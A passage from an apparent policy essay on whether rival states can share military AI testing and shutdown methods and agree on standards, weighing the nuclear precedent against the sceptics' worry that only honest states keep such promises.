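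Rivals can therefore share safety technology even when they are prepared to destroy each other. But a lock on a nuclear missile does not improve its range or accuracy, while testing AI software for dangerous faults often makes it a better weapon. The nuclear precedent therefore best supports sharing shutdown methods and general procedures. It also suggests that states accept ideas from each other more readily than equipment. When the United States helped Pakistan to protect its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. A Chinese laboratory that received test software from the Pentagon would be just as suspicious, but it could build its own version from a published procedure.

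Some people want states to agree on shared standards as well as exchange methods. Gilad Abiri, who has argued that countries gain little by dropping safety rules for a lead in AI, proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. He is writing about AI in general, but for weapons, a common standard would at least let each state describe its tests in terms the other understood. Officials who wanted more time to test could also point to the standard when their superiors pressed them to hurry.

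### Whether promises bind only the honest

Sceptics think these declarations and talks help whoever cheats. A state that keeps its word accepts delays and limits that a rival can agree to and then secretly ignore. Since nobody can reliably inspect the software, the honest state may not discover the cheating until a war.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives them some support. Russia never joined it and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty because they felt they now needed mines. The treaty had kept these states from using mines for years, and they did not cheat, but they stayed in it only until they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never joined. The second duty is meant for the same situation, in which a state fears a rival.

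The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a promise to test, because a state that gives up a weapon its rival secretly keeps may lose a war as a result. A promise to test commits a state to something it already owes the civilians its weapons might kill, and testing gives it a more reliable weapon. Testing also takes time, which could matter a great deal if war is close, but the duty to test before use would require that time even if no other state had signed anything.

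No talks since 2023 are known to have changed how any country tests its weapons. Much military testing is secret, so a change could have gone unnoticed, but a government that tightened its tests because of an agreement would have had good reason to announce it.
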